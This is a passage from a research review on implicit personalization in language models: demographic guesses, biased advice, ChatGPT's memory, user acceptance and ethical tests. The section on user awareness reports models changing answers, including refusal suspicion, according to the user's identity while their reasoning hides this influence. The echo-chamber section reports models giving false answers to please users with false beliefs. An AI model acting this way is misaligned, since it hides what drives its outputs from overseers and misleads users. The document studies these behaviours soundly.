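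Kimi had to guess everything in one reply with its reasoning mode off, and the researchers had not measured its advice. They therefore also trained probes on the activations of two models whose advice they had measured, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the later layers, the probes generally beat simple guessing. The best scored about 0.7 at telling two equally common groups apart, where chance is 0.5. The activations held some information about the user, but not enough for reliable guesses.

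Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to predict each model's advice from the preceding conversation. They used a regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful features towards zero, and gave it the topic, emotions, politeness, reading level, other features of the wording, and the participant's demographics. The regression explained 77.5% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations after Community Alignment chats. Chats about luxury travel led to higher recommended salaries, while chats about budget travel or job hunting led to lower ones.

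Some of the other links are harder to explain. Users who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor. A chat about abortion made Gemma's legal answers more favorable to the user and Qwen3.6 27B's less favorable.

Groups of users can get different answers from a model because they tend to talk about different topics. Younger PRISM participants discussed job hunting more often, and on average they got slightly lower salary recommendations. Women and non-binary participants talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and got more liberal answers to political questions. A model could produce both results without guessing anyone's age or gender.

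The researchers who collected the Community Alignment chats supplied the opening message in about three-quarters of them, so participants had less freedom to choose topics typical of their group. For the attributes that both datasets recorded, 28.3% of tests on these chats found a significant group difference, compared with 48.3% for PRISM. This fits the explanation that topic choice contributes to group differences, although the datasets also differ in other ways, such as the participants' countries.

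Topic affected Gemma's salary recommendations more than group did, but most of the difference between users came from something else. When two PRISM participants belonged to the same group and discussed the same topic, their recommendations still differed by $1,494 on average. The difference was $1,508 when only their group differed and $1,678 when only their topic did.

Adding topic to the regression also reduced the weight of demographics by only 14% on average. For PRISM, where people chose their own topics, the reduction works out to about 7%. PRISM's 22 topic categories may be too broad to capture what people talked about, but these figures don't show that topic accounts for most of the differences between groups.

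### Why wording can still discriminate

People who write in African American English are worse off if a model gives them worse advice, whether or not it has formed a belief about their race. In Tonneau and colleagues' test, OLMo 2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower when the question was in dialect. Hofmann and colleagues likewise found that models judged dialect speakers more harshly in prompts that didn't mention race.

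One objection is that translating a text between dialects can change its meaning. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, six models labelled the sentiment of real tweets and of their standard English translations, and the labels differed for 15% to 53% of pairs. To test for translation errors, the researchers translated the standard versions back into dialect and kept only the tweets whose label stayed the same after the round trip and whose back-translation native speakers found natural. For Gemma 3 27B, agreement between labels for the two dialects rose only from 84.9% to 86.6%, so faulty translation explained little of the disagreement.

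Naming a group can also affect a model's answers more than text in the group's dialect does. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that models showed bias against text in seven regional dialects, but more bias when the prompt called someone a dialect speaker. In Hofmann and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, naming African Americans produced more favorable stereotypes than text in African American English did. A test that uses only labels could therefore overstate bias for one group and miss it for another.

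Yan and colleagues' removal of a race direction suggests that a model's internal representation of a user's race can affect its film recommendations. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for such effects in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using clinical notes that either stated a patient's race or only hinted at it, for example through the patient's language. The neurons they linked to stated race overlapped only partly with those they linked to hints, which may help explain why different cues have different effects.

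Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian from the hints alone. When Hu and colleagues reversed the effect of the neurons linked to stated Asian identity, this error disappeared, and about 80% of the new answers were correct. But this is a weak test of whether a belief affects advice, because the task was to name a race and the neurons were in the last few layers and promoted words such as "Asian".

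A model can also recognize a group without stereotyping it. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) reduced Gemma 2 9B's stereotypes about race, gender and professions by removing selected internal features. The model could still recognize demographic groups from names.

But a model with no belief about race isn't necessarily fair. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Its agreement with openly racist statements fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when it had to pair "black" and "white" with other words, the share of answers linking "black" to negative traits, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

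In the 8B version, the activations suggested that the trained model was representing "black" as a color. Making it represent the word as a race reduced the biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Some of the original pairings may have come from color symbolism, and a word-pairing task is very different from giving a user advice. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a model will treat people equally if it doesn't represent their race.

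### What a sound test needs

To find out whether some groups get worse advice, researchers need real messages from many people, with their own dialects and topics. Controlling for topic would hide part of the disadvantage. For example, younger people might get lower salary recommendations because they talk about job hunting, but the lower recommendations would still disadvantage them.

To test whether a model acts on a belief about the user, a study should vary that belief and keep everything else the same. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users give, reporting the results for each, and checking how strongly each cue signals the group and what else it changes. A test of names also needs a neutral memory note to measure the effect of adding any note. Chat histories from different groups should cover the same topics. For dialect, Hofmann and colleagues' study is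 a good example because it matched the meaning of the texts and compared the results with those for another dialect and for garbled text.

The number of people matters more than the number of questions. Suppose researchers want to detect a salary gap of $360, about the average that Neplenbroek and colleagues found between the most distant groups. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

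n ≈ 16(σ / δ)²,

where δ is the gap and σ is the standard deviation between individuals. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level. Gemma's average difference of $1,494 between similar users implies a σ of about $1,300 if the recommendations are roughly normally distributed. The researchers would then need about 200 people per group, and asking the same five people thousands of questions would not make up for the shortfall.

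Finally, researchers can keep the text the same and remove the model's representation of the user's group, as Yan and colleagues did. If the gap in answers remains, wording or topic becomes the more likely cause, though the removal may have missed part of that representation.

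## Can a user see what the model has assumed?

A researcher can change a cue and compare thousands of answers, but a user normally sees one answer and doesn't know what somebody else would have received. To find out what the model has assumed, the user can read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, ask the model, or open the memory that the product keeps.

### The model's written reasoning

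*User awareness in frontier models* (Transluce, August 2026), by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, examines how models respond to particular, recognizable people and whether the models' reasoning mentions the user.

Most of the experiments used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which puts the e-mail address of the user's Anthropic account in the model's context. The researchers supplied an address and, in the main tests, a short memory note with the user's name and employer or job, so Claude did not have to guess who was writing. Zhong and colleagues say models can identify some authors from their style alone, but these experiments did not test whether such a guess has the same effect as being told.

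They compared 280 identities in four groups of 70:

- famous people in AI, including 23 safety and alignment researchers
- invented people with ordinary names and the same employers as the famous ones
- famous people outside AI, such as actors and athletes
- invented members of the US public, as a baseline

The invented AI employees help separate the effect of a famous name from the effect of a famous employer. If the employer alone mattered, Claude would treat them like their famous colleagues.

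The researchers tested each identity on four tasks of about 100 items each, and the right response to an item did not depend on who was asking. In one dilemma, Claude is handing out a fixed number of food vouchers when a starving person who is not on the list asks for one. The researchers averaged the results for each identity and subtracted the average for the US public.

| Task | What Claude had to do | Average shift for famous AI figures |
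|---|---|---|
| Predicting its behavior | Choose an action in a dilemma, then state its confidence that it would really act that way | −1.4 percentage points |
| Estimating its ability | Estimate its chance of solving a very hard exam question | −1.5 percentage points |
| Grading | Score an answer from 1 to 10 | −0.11 points |
| Borderline requests | Respond to a request that might be harmful | Similar refusal rate |

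The invented AI employees produced smaller shifts in the same direction. Celebrities from outside AI hardly changed Claude's confidence in its own behavior, so fame alone does not explain the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other tasks. The researchers chose these models partly because they showed some of the largest effects in a pilot, so the averages may be higher than for a typical model.

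A shift of a point or two would make little difference, but some individuals produced much larger ones. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behavior fell by 5.0 points. That is nearly eight standard deviations, since the averages for members of the public had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Askell, and 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment, and they think the behavior is almost certainly an unintended result of training.

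Claude's reasoning almost never mentioned who the user was. GPT-5.4-mini checked the reasoning in 14,066 trials, taken from the identities with the most extreme shifts. It found a reference to the user's identity in 118 of them (0.84%) and a suspicion that the exchange was a test in 1.5%.

The 0.84% figure has two limitations. For Claude Sonnet, only a summary of the reasoning was available, and a summary can leave things out. Trials in which a model wrote no reasoning were also counted as having no mention, so the share among trials with reasoning could be higher. Claude determines when to reason, and it did so on only 19% of borderline requests from members of the public, so most of those users would have had no reasoning to read.

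Even a complete record might not have explained the change. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the behavior task with reasoning switched off, the average shift for famous AI figures was still 80% to 83% as large, and the shift for Askell stayed at about 5 points, so most of the effect arose without written reasoning. Zhong and colleagues compare this result with an earlier finding by Turpin and colleagues that a hint in the prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

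Reasoning seems to reveal more when the prompt states a trait outright. In another test, the researchers invented 32 employees of AI companies and varied only their job descriptions. Some worked on routing requests between servers, and others tested Claude for misaligned behavior. When the note described the testing job, Claude's confidence fell by 3.8 points on average with reasoning on, but by only 1.7 points with it off. For some of these users, Claude discussed their identity in up to 25% of its responses. A user who reads the reasoning may therefore notice explicit personalization but miss the effect of what the model associates with a name.

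### Newer models mention the user less

Zhong and colleagues then made a narrower comparison of 24 models from Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus lines and the GPT, GLM, DeepSeek and Gemini Flash families. They used only the behavior and grading tasks, with 200 items each, and compared Askell with four invented users, two with Anthropic e-mail addresses and two with Gmail addresses. A system prompt gave the user's name and e-mail address, so again no model had to guess who the user was.

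Confidence was lower for Askell than for the Gmail users in 22 of the 24 models. The drop was significant in 16 of these after a correction for multiple tests, and no model showed a significant increase. The effect did not grow or shrink steadily with newer versions.

Models varied widely in how often their reasoning mentioned the user. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, while the newest GPT and Claude models tested did so in less than 3%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mentioned the user in under 2% of traces, although the user's identity still changed their answers significantly. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the clear exception among recent models, at 63%.

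One possible reason for the decline is that companies now show summaries instead of the full reasoning. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because mentions also became less common in GLM and DeepSeek, whose developers release the models openly. The study does not establish the cause.

Gemini's 63% doesn't mean its users can see how they affected the answer. A model can mention that the user works at Anthropic and then ignore it, or use the information without saying how. The user also can't tell from a mention what the answer would have been for someone else.

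Using Askell for this comparison may hide larger effects in other models. When Zhong and colleagues ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest shift and Askell came 45th. The second largest came from an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, a safety organization, so a large shift evidently doesn't always require a famous name.

These experiments show that a model's reasoning can omit an influence on its answer, but they don't measure how often it omits a guess about an ordinary user's age or education. The tasks were also unusual, since few people ask a chatbot how confident it is that it would keep its word. In pilot tests with more objective questions, the researchers found no effect of identity and dropped those tasks.

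### Asking the model

Asking a model directly what it knows about a user can reveal that it recognises them, even when its reasoning doesn't mention it. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a user's name and professional background and asked, "What do you know about me?" The model recalled specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of famous users. It sometimes hedged, as in "if you happen to be *the* Nico Rosberg", and did so more often when given only an e-mail address.

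Most people have no public achievements for a model to recall, so they would be asking about its guesses. Studies by Kantharuban and colleagues and by Neplenbroek and colleagues showed that models rarely state such guesses or confirm that one affected an answer.

A model can more easily report text that it has been given. Zhong and colleagues show Claude Fable 5 explaining which details in a Claude Code session identify the user. According to OpenAI's guide to memory, users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them. The answers to such questions can include a name or a saved preference, but they don't show whether that information changed a particular response, or whether the model inferred something else from the user's spelling.

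### What ChatGPT's memory contains

Memory is the only place where a product stores some of its assumptions as sentences that a user can check. In October 2026, several news outlets reported what researchers had found there, under headlines such as Harrison Dupré's *ChatGPT Is Building Detailed Psychological Profiles of Its Users* (2026).

The reports were about *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a paper presented at the ACM Web Conference 2026. In it, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) analyzed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly from Europe and the United States, who had used their right under European data protection law to get a copy of their data and then donated it. All were regular users with at least 100 conversations. The histories of 65 of them contained memory entries, 2,050 in total.

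Dash and colleagues searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". They found a request in 84 cases and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% of entries on its own. The search would have missed requests phrased differently, so the true share may be somewhat lower. OpenAI's rules allow ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) points out that the 96% figure does not mean users had no control over their memories.

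The "psychological profiles" in the headlines refer to the 52% of entries that GPT-4o labelled as describing the user's state of mind. On a smaller sample, its labels agreed with those of human annotators 93% of the time. But the definition was broad, covering emotions, beliefs, intentions and desires, and desires included ordinary preferences and goals. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries. Emotions appeared in 14%, which is about 7% of all entries.

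Some entries were still very personal. One recorded that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user feared failure in career decisions. Some people's memories could fairly be called a "detailed psychological profile", but the 52% also includes trivial cases, such as a user who said their hair looked like a basket of bananas.

The study's figures on sensitive information are more troubling, because OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save such information unless the user asks. GPT-4o labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data as European law defines it, and 7%, or roughly 140 entries, as containing data in specially protected categories, most often about health. The researchers found only 84 requests to save information of any kind, so by their count at least 50 or so of those 140 entries were saved without a request. However, these labels are less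 reliable than the psychological ones, and matched the human annotators' labels only 74% of the time.

### How a guess becomes a stored fact

One user wrote, "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved the memory "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend.

The saved sentence contains the conclusion but not the request behind it, and nothing marks it as a guess. In later conversations, ChatGPT gives the model the entry in the same form as a preference the user stated. A guess that might have affected one list of bands can then affect suggestions for concerts or birthday presents months later. Those suggestions are still implicit personalization, because the user never said they liked Nirvana, but the model no longer has to infer that preference.

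To estimate how common this is, Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well each entry followed from the user's history:

| Rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarized | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

GPT-4o rated the Nirvana entry as weakly supported. It classed another entry as a logical inference. In that case, a user had asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, and ChatGPT saved that the user wanted to improve their energy levels by adjusting their diet. Some of the unsupported entries may have been correct, because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded. For example, ChatGPT saved a name after a user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter.

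Most of the entries therefore record things users said, and using them later is closer to explicit personalization than to implicit user modelling. About a quarter were partly inferred or lacked clear support. Even a well-supported entry can mislead if the fact was only true for a week, or if the user was asking on behalf of someone else.

The paper also describes 84% of memories as directly grounded in what the user wrote, a figure that news reports repeated. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers measured how many of an entry's words also appeared in the user's history, and they counted earlier memories, which ChatGPT had written, as part of that history. When they compared entries with only the messages that triggered them, the figure was 47%. Shared words also don't show that a conclusion is right, since "Nirvana" would appear in both the request and the memory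 even if the memory's conclusion were wrong.

Dash and colleagues suggest that old memories may influence new ones, because the overlap rose from 70% to 84% when they added memories from past conversations. Adding almost any text would increase the overlap, so this does not show that ChatGPT builds one guess on another. But it could, for example, save that someone likes Nirvana and then treat a question about guitars as further evidence of an interest in rock music.

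### What OpenAI changed in 2026

The memories in this study came from ChatGPT's older system, which saved one entry at a time. Users could open the list and delete an entry such as "User likes Nirvana". In June 2026, OpenAI introduced the improved background process described earlier. Users now see a summary page, which they can correct, and they can add instructions about what ChatGPT should bring up.

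The new system can correct some mistakes that the old one could not. For example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to a record of a past trip once July is over. OpenAI describes evaluations of whether ChatGPT recalls useful facts, follows preferences and accounts for the passage of time. None of these measures how often its memory contains something the user never said.

OpenAI says the summary may also leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that it does not list separately. Selecting "Don't mention this again" only reduces future references and leaves the original source in place. Some users can switch back to the old list of saved memories.

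By May 2026, OpenAI had added another way to check. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes "memory sources", a control that shows some of the context behind a personalized answer, such as a past chat, a custom instruction, a file or an e-mail. Users who were shown the old chat about Nirvana could see why ChatGPT keeps recommending grunge, but they might still have to work out what it had concluded from the chat. OpenAI also warns that the sources may not include everything that shaped the answer.

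More people now have a reason to check what a model has assumed about them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced that the improved personalization would reach free accounts from June 9, using a reduced set of past chats.

Sometimes the user can see the assumptions in the answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and ChatGPT's answer begins with a list of details about the user, including an interest in wildlife photography and a need for strong air conditioning. If any of these are wrong, the user can say so before booking a hotel. Without the list, the same answer would be much harder to correct.

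Users can also run a rough test of whether stored information changes the model's answers. ChatGPT's temporary chats have an "Unpersonalized" option that leaves out memories and custom instructions. A user can ask the same question there and in an ordinary chat, preferably several times each. A consistent difference would suggest that the stored information affects the answers. The test cannot reveal guesses based on the question's wording, which is the same in both chats.

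### How bias builds up in memory

A user who read every stored memory would still not know how those memories affect later answers. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this problem with users who told prejudiced stories about other people.

Each simulation lasted 100 turns. The simulated user asked ordinary exam questions, and GPT-5 nano rewrote up to 30% of them to include a prejudiced remark while keeping the question solvable. In these remarks, the user blamed a setback on a social group, expressed patronizing concern or presented a stereotype as a statistic. Ma and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-Next 80B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with three memory systems (Mem0, LangMem and Letta).

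Every 20 turns, they paused the conversation and had the model make decisions about invented people, such as what salary percentile a worker should receive. The people in matched scenarios differed only in a trait such as race, age or religion. The model could consult its memory, but the test itself left no trace there. Ma and colleagues then measured how far apart the groups' average scores were:

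bias = √[(1/K) Σₖ (sₖ − s)²],

where K is the number of groups, sₖ is the average score for group k, and s is the average across groups. If three groups receive average scores of 60, 50 and 40 out of 100, the bias is about 8.2. If all three receive 50, it is zero.

Bias grew as prejudiced stories accumulated, but more in some models than in others. With 30% of messages rewritten, DeepSeek's average bias rose by 5.65 points after 80 turns with Mem0, but by only 1.72 with Letta. Claude Haiku 3's rose by 0.72 with Mem0 and 0.23 with Letta. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed fairly stable. So did Llama 3.2 3B, perhaps because such a small model makes less use of its context.

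When the researchers inserted only one kind of prejudice, bias about other traits also increased in 70% of the comparisons. That figure counts even tiny increases, and random variation alone would produce an increase about half the time. For instance, stories that portrayed poor people as unreliable often led to harsher treatment of racial minorities in hiring decisions. Prejudice about age, however, often reduced other biases.

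This result shows that stored text can influence decisions on a different subject, but it did not test implicit personalization, because both the prejudice and the decisions concerned people other than the user. A user who checked the model's stored memory might find an old complaint about a colleague and not realize that it was affecting the salaries the model recommended.

Ma and colleagues also tried making the bias visible to the model. A separate auditor model with no long-term memory labelled the prejudice in stored memories before the main model used them. With DeepSeek V3.1 as the auditor, DeepSeek's own bias grew 43% to 55% less, depending on the memory system. Llama 3.2 3B was a poor auditor, and with two of the three memory systems the bias grew slightly more than it had without labels.

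## Do users expect and accept this, and when is it justified?

People rarely complain that a chatbot took them for a beginner or a woman, but most have no way of noticing that it did. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether users know that models make such guesses, whether they mind, and whether they would approve if they knew what the model had guessed and how the guess changed its answer.

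### Showing people guesses from their own chats

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. The participants lived in the United States and were aged 18 to 54. Half were women, and 15 used language models every day.

Each participant uploaded their history to a tool that first listed facts from the messages, for example that the user wanted help with a sick-leave note and had woken up with a fever again. The tool then drew conclusions that went beyond those facts, for example that the user might feel pressure to work while ill. Participants could trace every conclusion to the messages it was based on.

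After browsing for about 15 minutes, participants picked one inference that stood out in each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behavior, relationships and goals. The tool then added the most sensitive remaining inference in each category. This gave 12 inferences per participant, except for one who had 11, and 215 in total. Participants rated each inference from 1 to 5 for qualities such as accuracy, usefulness, surprise and comfort.

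Participants were mostly comfortable with the inferences, with an average rating of 4.0. When asked how they felt about the whole set, their ratings averaged 4.3 for interest and 1.7 for being upset or afraid. This counts against the idea that users generally object to such guesses. The tool had chosen about half of the inferences for their sensitivity, so a random selection might have bothered people even less.

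Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They reacted worst when an inference was both intrusive and surprising.

| Participants' rating of the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest on both intrusiveness and surprise | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

One woman saw the inference that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute it, but she hadn't expected the system to infer it from her earlier conversations. Fifteen participants raised similar concerns about how the system got its information. They knew that ChatGPT had their messages, but not always what a model could infer from them.

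Participants also objected to some correct inferences. They rated 166 of the 215 inferences as accurate, but thought 23 of the accurate ones were of little use to the system. One person used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Fifteen accurate inferences made people uncomfortable, including one that connected legal records with a participant's gender identity.

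Another 22 inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. Some of the mistakes came from text that did not describe the user. The tool treated a detail in a pasted job advertisement as a fact about the applicant, and took a brainstorming session for a business course as a sign of an interest in acting.

Participants wanted different controls for different problems. They wanted to correct or withdraw wrong inferences, and to restrict who could use accurate ones. Some wanted inferences from a single task to expire when that task ended. For tools that act on a user's behalf, such as by making purchases, participants wanted to approve each action.

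They were much more comfortable with the chatbot's provider using an inference (3.75 on average) than with advertisers (2.58) or other companies' tools that act for the user (2.34) doing so. They were most comfortable with the provider using inferences about interests (4.17) and least comfortable with it using those about relationships (3.11). Even the nine participants with the strongest privacy concerns averaged 3.56 for the provider.

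The 3.75 came from a question in which Monteiro and colleagues asked about the provider using an inference to improve future conversations, and most people like improvements. Agreeing to that does not mean agreeing to a lower salary recommendation. The questions also paired each recipient with only one purpose, so the low score for advertisers may reflect a dislike of targeted advertising as well as distrust of advertisers.

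No participant saw an answer that had changed because of an inference. One participant raised the possibility, and found visible recommendations less intrusive "if you're not changing how it talks to you". This is only one remark, but it is about implicit personalization itself, whereas the ratings are about the model's guesses.

The sample was also small, young and familiar with AI, and it included only people willing to run their chat history through a research tool. Monteiro and colleagues point out that their tool's inferences may differ from ChatGPT's.

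### A larger study with phones

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) tested reactions among 465 American adults, who installed an app that collected their contacts, calendar entries, current location and ten photos. Llama 3.3 70B and a 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that can read images then made five inferences about each person. The researchers had told the models to look for sensitive subjects, such as politics, relationships and medical diagnoses.

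Participants rated 49% of the inferences as accurate and another 17% as somewhat accurate. They were comfortable with 66% of the accurate ones, but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Earlier research on advertising profiles had suggested instead that people find accurate guesses creepy and are relieved by wrong ones.

However, accuracy was only weakly correlated with comfort (0.26). When people disliked an accurate inference, they usually said the subject was sensitive or private. Some people liked the mistakes. One person whose income the model had overestimated wrote, "I would like to have high income and have people think that." So a user can be comfortable with a guess that would lead to bad advice, such as a budget they can't afford.

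After seeing the inferences, 52% of participants said they would change how they gave apps access to their data, and 28% said they would not. Thirteen people said they had become more willing to share. About 14% said they now understood better what companies could infer, which suggests they had underestimated it.

People accepted most of the accurate inferences yet planned to share less, perhaps because someone can accept one guess in a research app and still not want a company to make thousands more. Radway and colleagues asked about sharing data with a social media company, and participants in the ChatGPT study also distinguished between the service they had chosen and everyone else.

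The 52% may be too high, because people who have just watched a demonstration of a privacy risk may feel obliged to promise to be careful. It could also be too low, because about half of the eligible people did not take part, and the most cautious were probably among them. However, those who took part scored about the same on a standard privacy questionnaire as people in earlier studies.

Both studies suggest that users underestimate what a model can infer, and that they often don't mind when they find out. Neither shows whether users would approve of how the model's guesses change their answers. To find out, researchers would have to show users their answer alongside the one they would have got without the guess. The TalkTuner dashboard is a step towards this because it displays the guess during the conversation.

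### Moral tests for a guess

Users may like an answer that harms them or somebody else, so their comfort isn't enough to justify a guess. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest judging each use of an attribute by three questions, which they take from three schools of moral philosophy.

*Consequentialists* judge an action by its results, so they would ask whether the personalized answer does more good than the ordinary one. Jin and colleagues recommend counting short- and long-term effects on both the user and other people, and distinguishing what satisfies the user from what actually benefits them.

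The chance that the guess is wrong matters too. Suppose it is right with probability p, that adapting to a right guess does an amount of good G, and that adapting to a wrong one does an amount of harm L. Adapting then helps on average only if

pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (G + L).

If a wrong guess does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should adapt its answer only when it is more than 80% sure of the guess. Kimi K2.6 guessed the gender of PRISM participants with 58.6% accuracy. At that accuracy, adapting is worthwhile only if a wrong guess does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good.

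*Deontologists* judge an action by duties and rights. Jin and colleagues reduce this to whether using the attribute breaks a law or regulation, such as one on privacy or discrimination. They add that if a system stores the attribute, its developers must consider who could use it later. Their test is narrower than deontology, since most deontologists think people have a duty not to deceive each other even where no law forbids it.

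*Contractualists* look for rules that people could agree to live under. Jin and colleagues ask whether people accept the practice after a public discussion, and whether users know about it and have consented. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whom they cite, is stricter and accepts a rule only if nobody could reasonably reject it. The two standards can disagree about a rule that benefits most people but harms a few.

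Jin and colleagues applied these ideas to three case studies. They consider it good for the user when a model gives American answers to Americans and British answers to Britons, but unethical when it gives lower-quality help to people who write in a nonstandard variety of English.

To test for that second kind, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 518 essay questions in African American English and in the style of someone learning English. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, then wrote essays, and an automatic grader scored them. Jin and colleagues conclude that only Alpaca's essays differed in quality. But by their stated significance threshold, six of the seven models had at least one significant difference between styles. The differences went in opposite directions in different models, so they do not show a general penalty for either style.

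Their third case is the *echo chamber*, in which a model gives more false answers to people who believe something false. In a typical prompt, the user says that the earth is flat and then asks whether vaccination causes autism. For GPT-4 and the Llama 2 and Vicuna models, accuracy was 7 to 9.5 percentage points lower with these users than with users who had stated a true belief. It was 2.6 points lower for Alpaca and no lower for GPT-3.5 Instruct.

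The models may have inferred that a flat-earther would like a false answer about vaccines. But a false statement in the prompt could also make further false statements more likely, even if the model guessed nothing about the user. The prompts with false beliefs were also longer, which may have affected the answers. Jin and colleagues consider the ethics of this case mixed, because the user is satisfied at first while society suffers. This judgment seems too generous, since a parent who gets a false answer about vaccines may be harmed as well.

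A model can also fail these tests by not adapting. Jin and colleagues call a model misaligned if it has an unethical kind of personalization or lacks an ethically desirable one.

Choi and colleagues offer a simpler rule of thumb. A model's adaptation to a user is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. A model can earn high ratings in training by serving users better or by exploiting what they fail to notice, and they proposed the rule to separate the two. A model that relies on the user's ignorance fails the test, because an informed user would see what it was doing.

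To be fully informed, a user has to know what answer they would otherwise have received. A woman who learns only that a model took her for a woman may not mind, but she may react differently if she sees that a man with the same qualifications would have got a higher figure. Users should also judge the practice before finding out whether the model's guess about them was right. Otherwise, people about whom the model happened to guess correctly will endorse a practice that fails everyone else.

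### Four cases

A guess is easiest to justify in a case like that of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and gets an exchange rate in euros. A right guess saves a clarifying question, and a wrong one does little harm as long as the answer names the currency so that the user can correct it. It's hard to see why anyone would object, even an American tourist. Users would have reason to object if the system then stored "French" as a fact about them and applied it to questions about taxes or health insurance.

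Simpler wording for a child is also easy to defend if the content stays the same. But simpler answers sometimes leave things out, as they did for the health questions from users who seemed to have low health literacy. An adult whom the model mistakes for a child can ask for more detail only if they realize something is missing.

The informed-endorsement test works badly for a young child, who can't be fully informed. A parent could judge the model's behaviour instead, or one could ask what the child would think of it as an adult. The parent and the grown child may disagree, for example about how frankly a model should answer a 12-year-old's question about sex.

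Laws against pay discrimination are mainly aimed at employers, and it is less clear how they apply to a chatbot that suggests a lower salary to a woman applying for a job. So Jin and colleagues' legal question could miss this problem. The example is partly hypothetical, because Kearney and colleagues found that Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men.

If employers punish women who ask for as much as men, asking for the lower figure might improve a woman's chances of getting the job. That is a reason to tell her about the risk and let her decide. If the model lowers the figure without telling her, she loses money when the employer would have paid more, and if it does this for many women, it helps to keep their pay down. Few women who saw both figures would endorse that, though many might endorse an answer that gave everyone the same figure and explained the risk.

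Changing a political fact to fit the user's apparent views is unjustified for a different reason. The changed version pleases the user only if they believe it, and they can't keep believing it once they learn that the model changed it to suit them. A user who wants to know what conservatives say about a tax can ask, and the model can describe those arguments accurately.

This case also shows why a user's endorsement isn't always enough. Someone might sincerely say in advance that they would rather hear pleasant falsehoods about politics, but their vote still affects other people, who haven't agreed to this. Choi and colleagues' rule considers only the user, so it needs to be combined with Jin and colleagues' question about effects on others.

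### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. A model may set aside the lowest-ranked instructions, called *guidelines*, because of "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history". For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing, even though the user never mentioned swearing.

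OpenAI allows implicit personalization in ChatGPT, but personalization should never override anything ranked above a guideline. For example, a model may use cues to decide whether to explain a piece of code or just supply it. OpenAI also wants models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask when appropriate.

The currency and the simpler wording fit these rules fairly well. On bending facts, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) offers some reassurance by pointing to a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. But this covers only what the company does on purpose, and a model that tells conservatives and progressives different facts more likely learned to do so in training.

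OpenAI also promises users transparency about the important rules behind its models' behavior, which it provides mainly by publishing the Model Spec. Users can learn from it that ChatGPT may respond to cues, but not what ChatGPT has guessed about them. The Model Spec describes aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow it. A later update, on August 18, 2026, clarified the principles for teenagers and the handling of false premises, among other changes, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

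To help set these defaults, OpenAI collected views from more than 1,000 people around the world on its models' default behaviour and the boundaries of personalization, and changed parts of the Model Spec in response. This is a step towards the public discussion that Jin and colleagues had in mind, but a thousand people are few compared with ChatGPT's more than a billion users, and those consulted cannot consent for everyone else.

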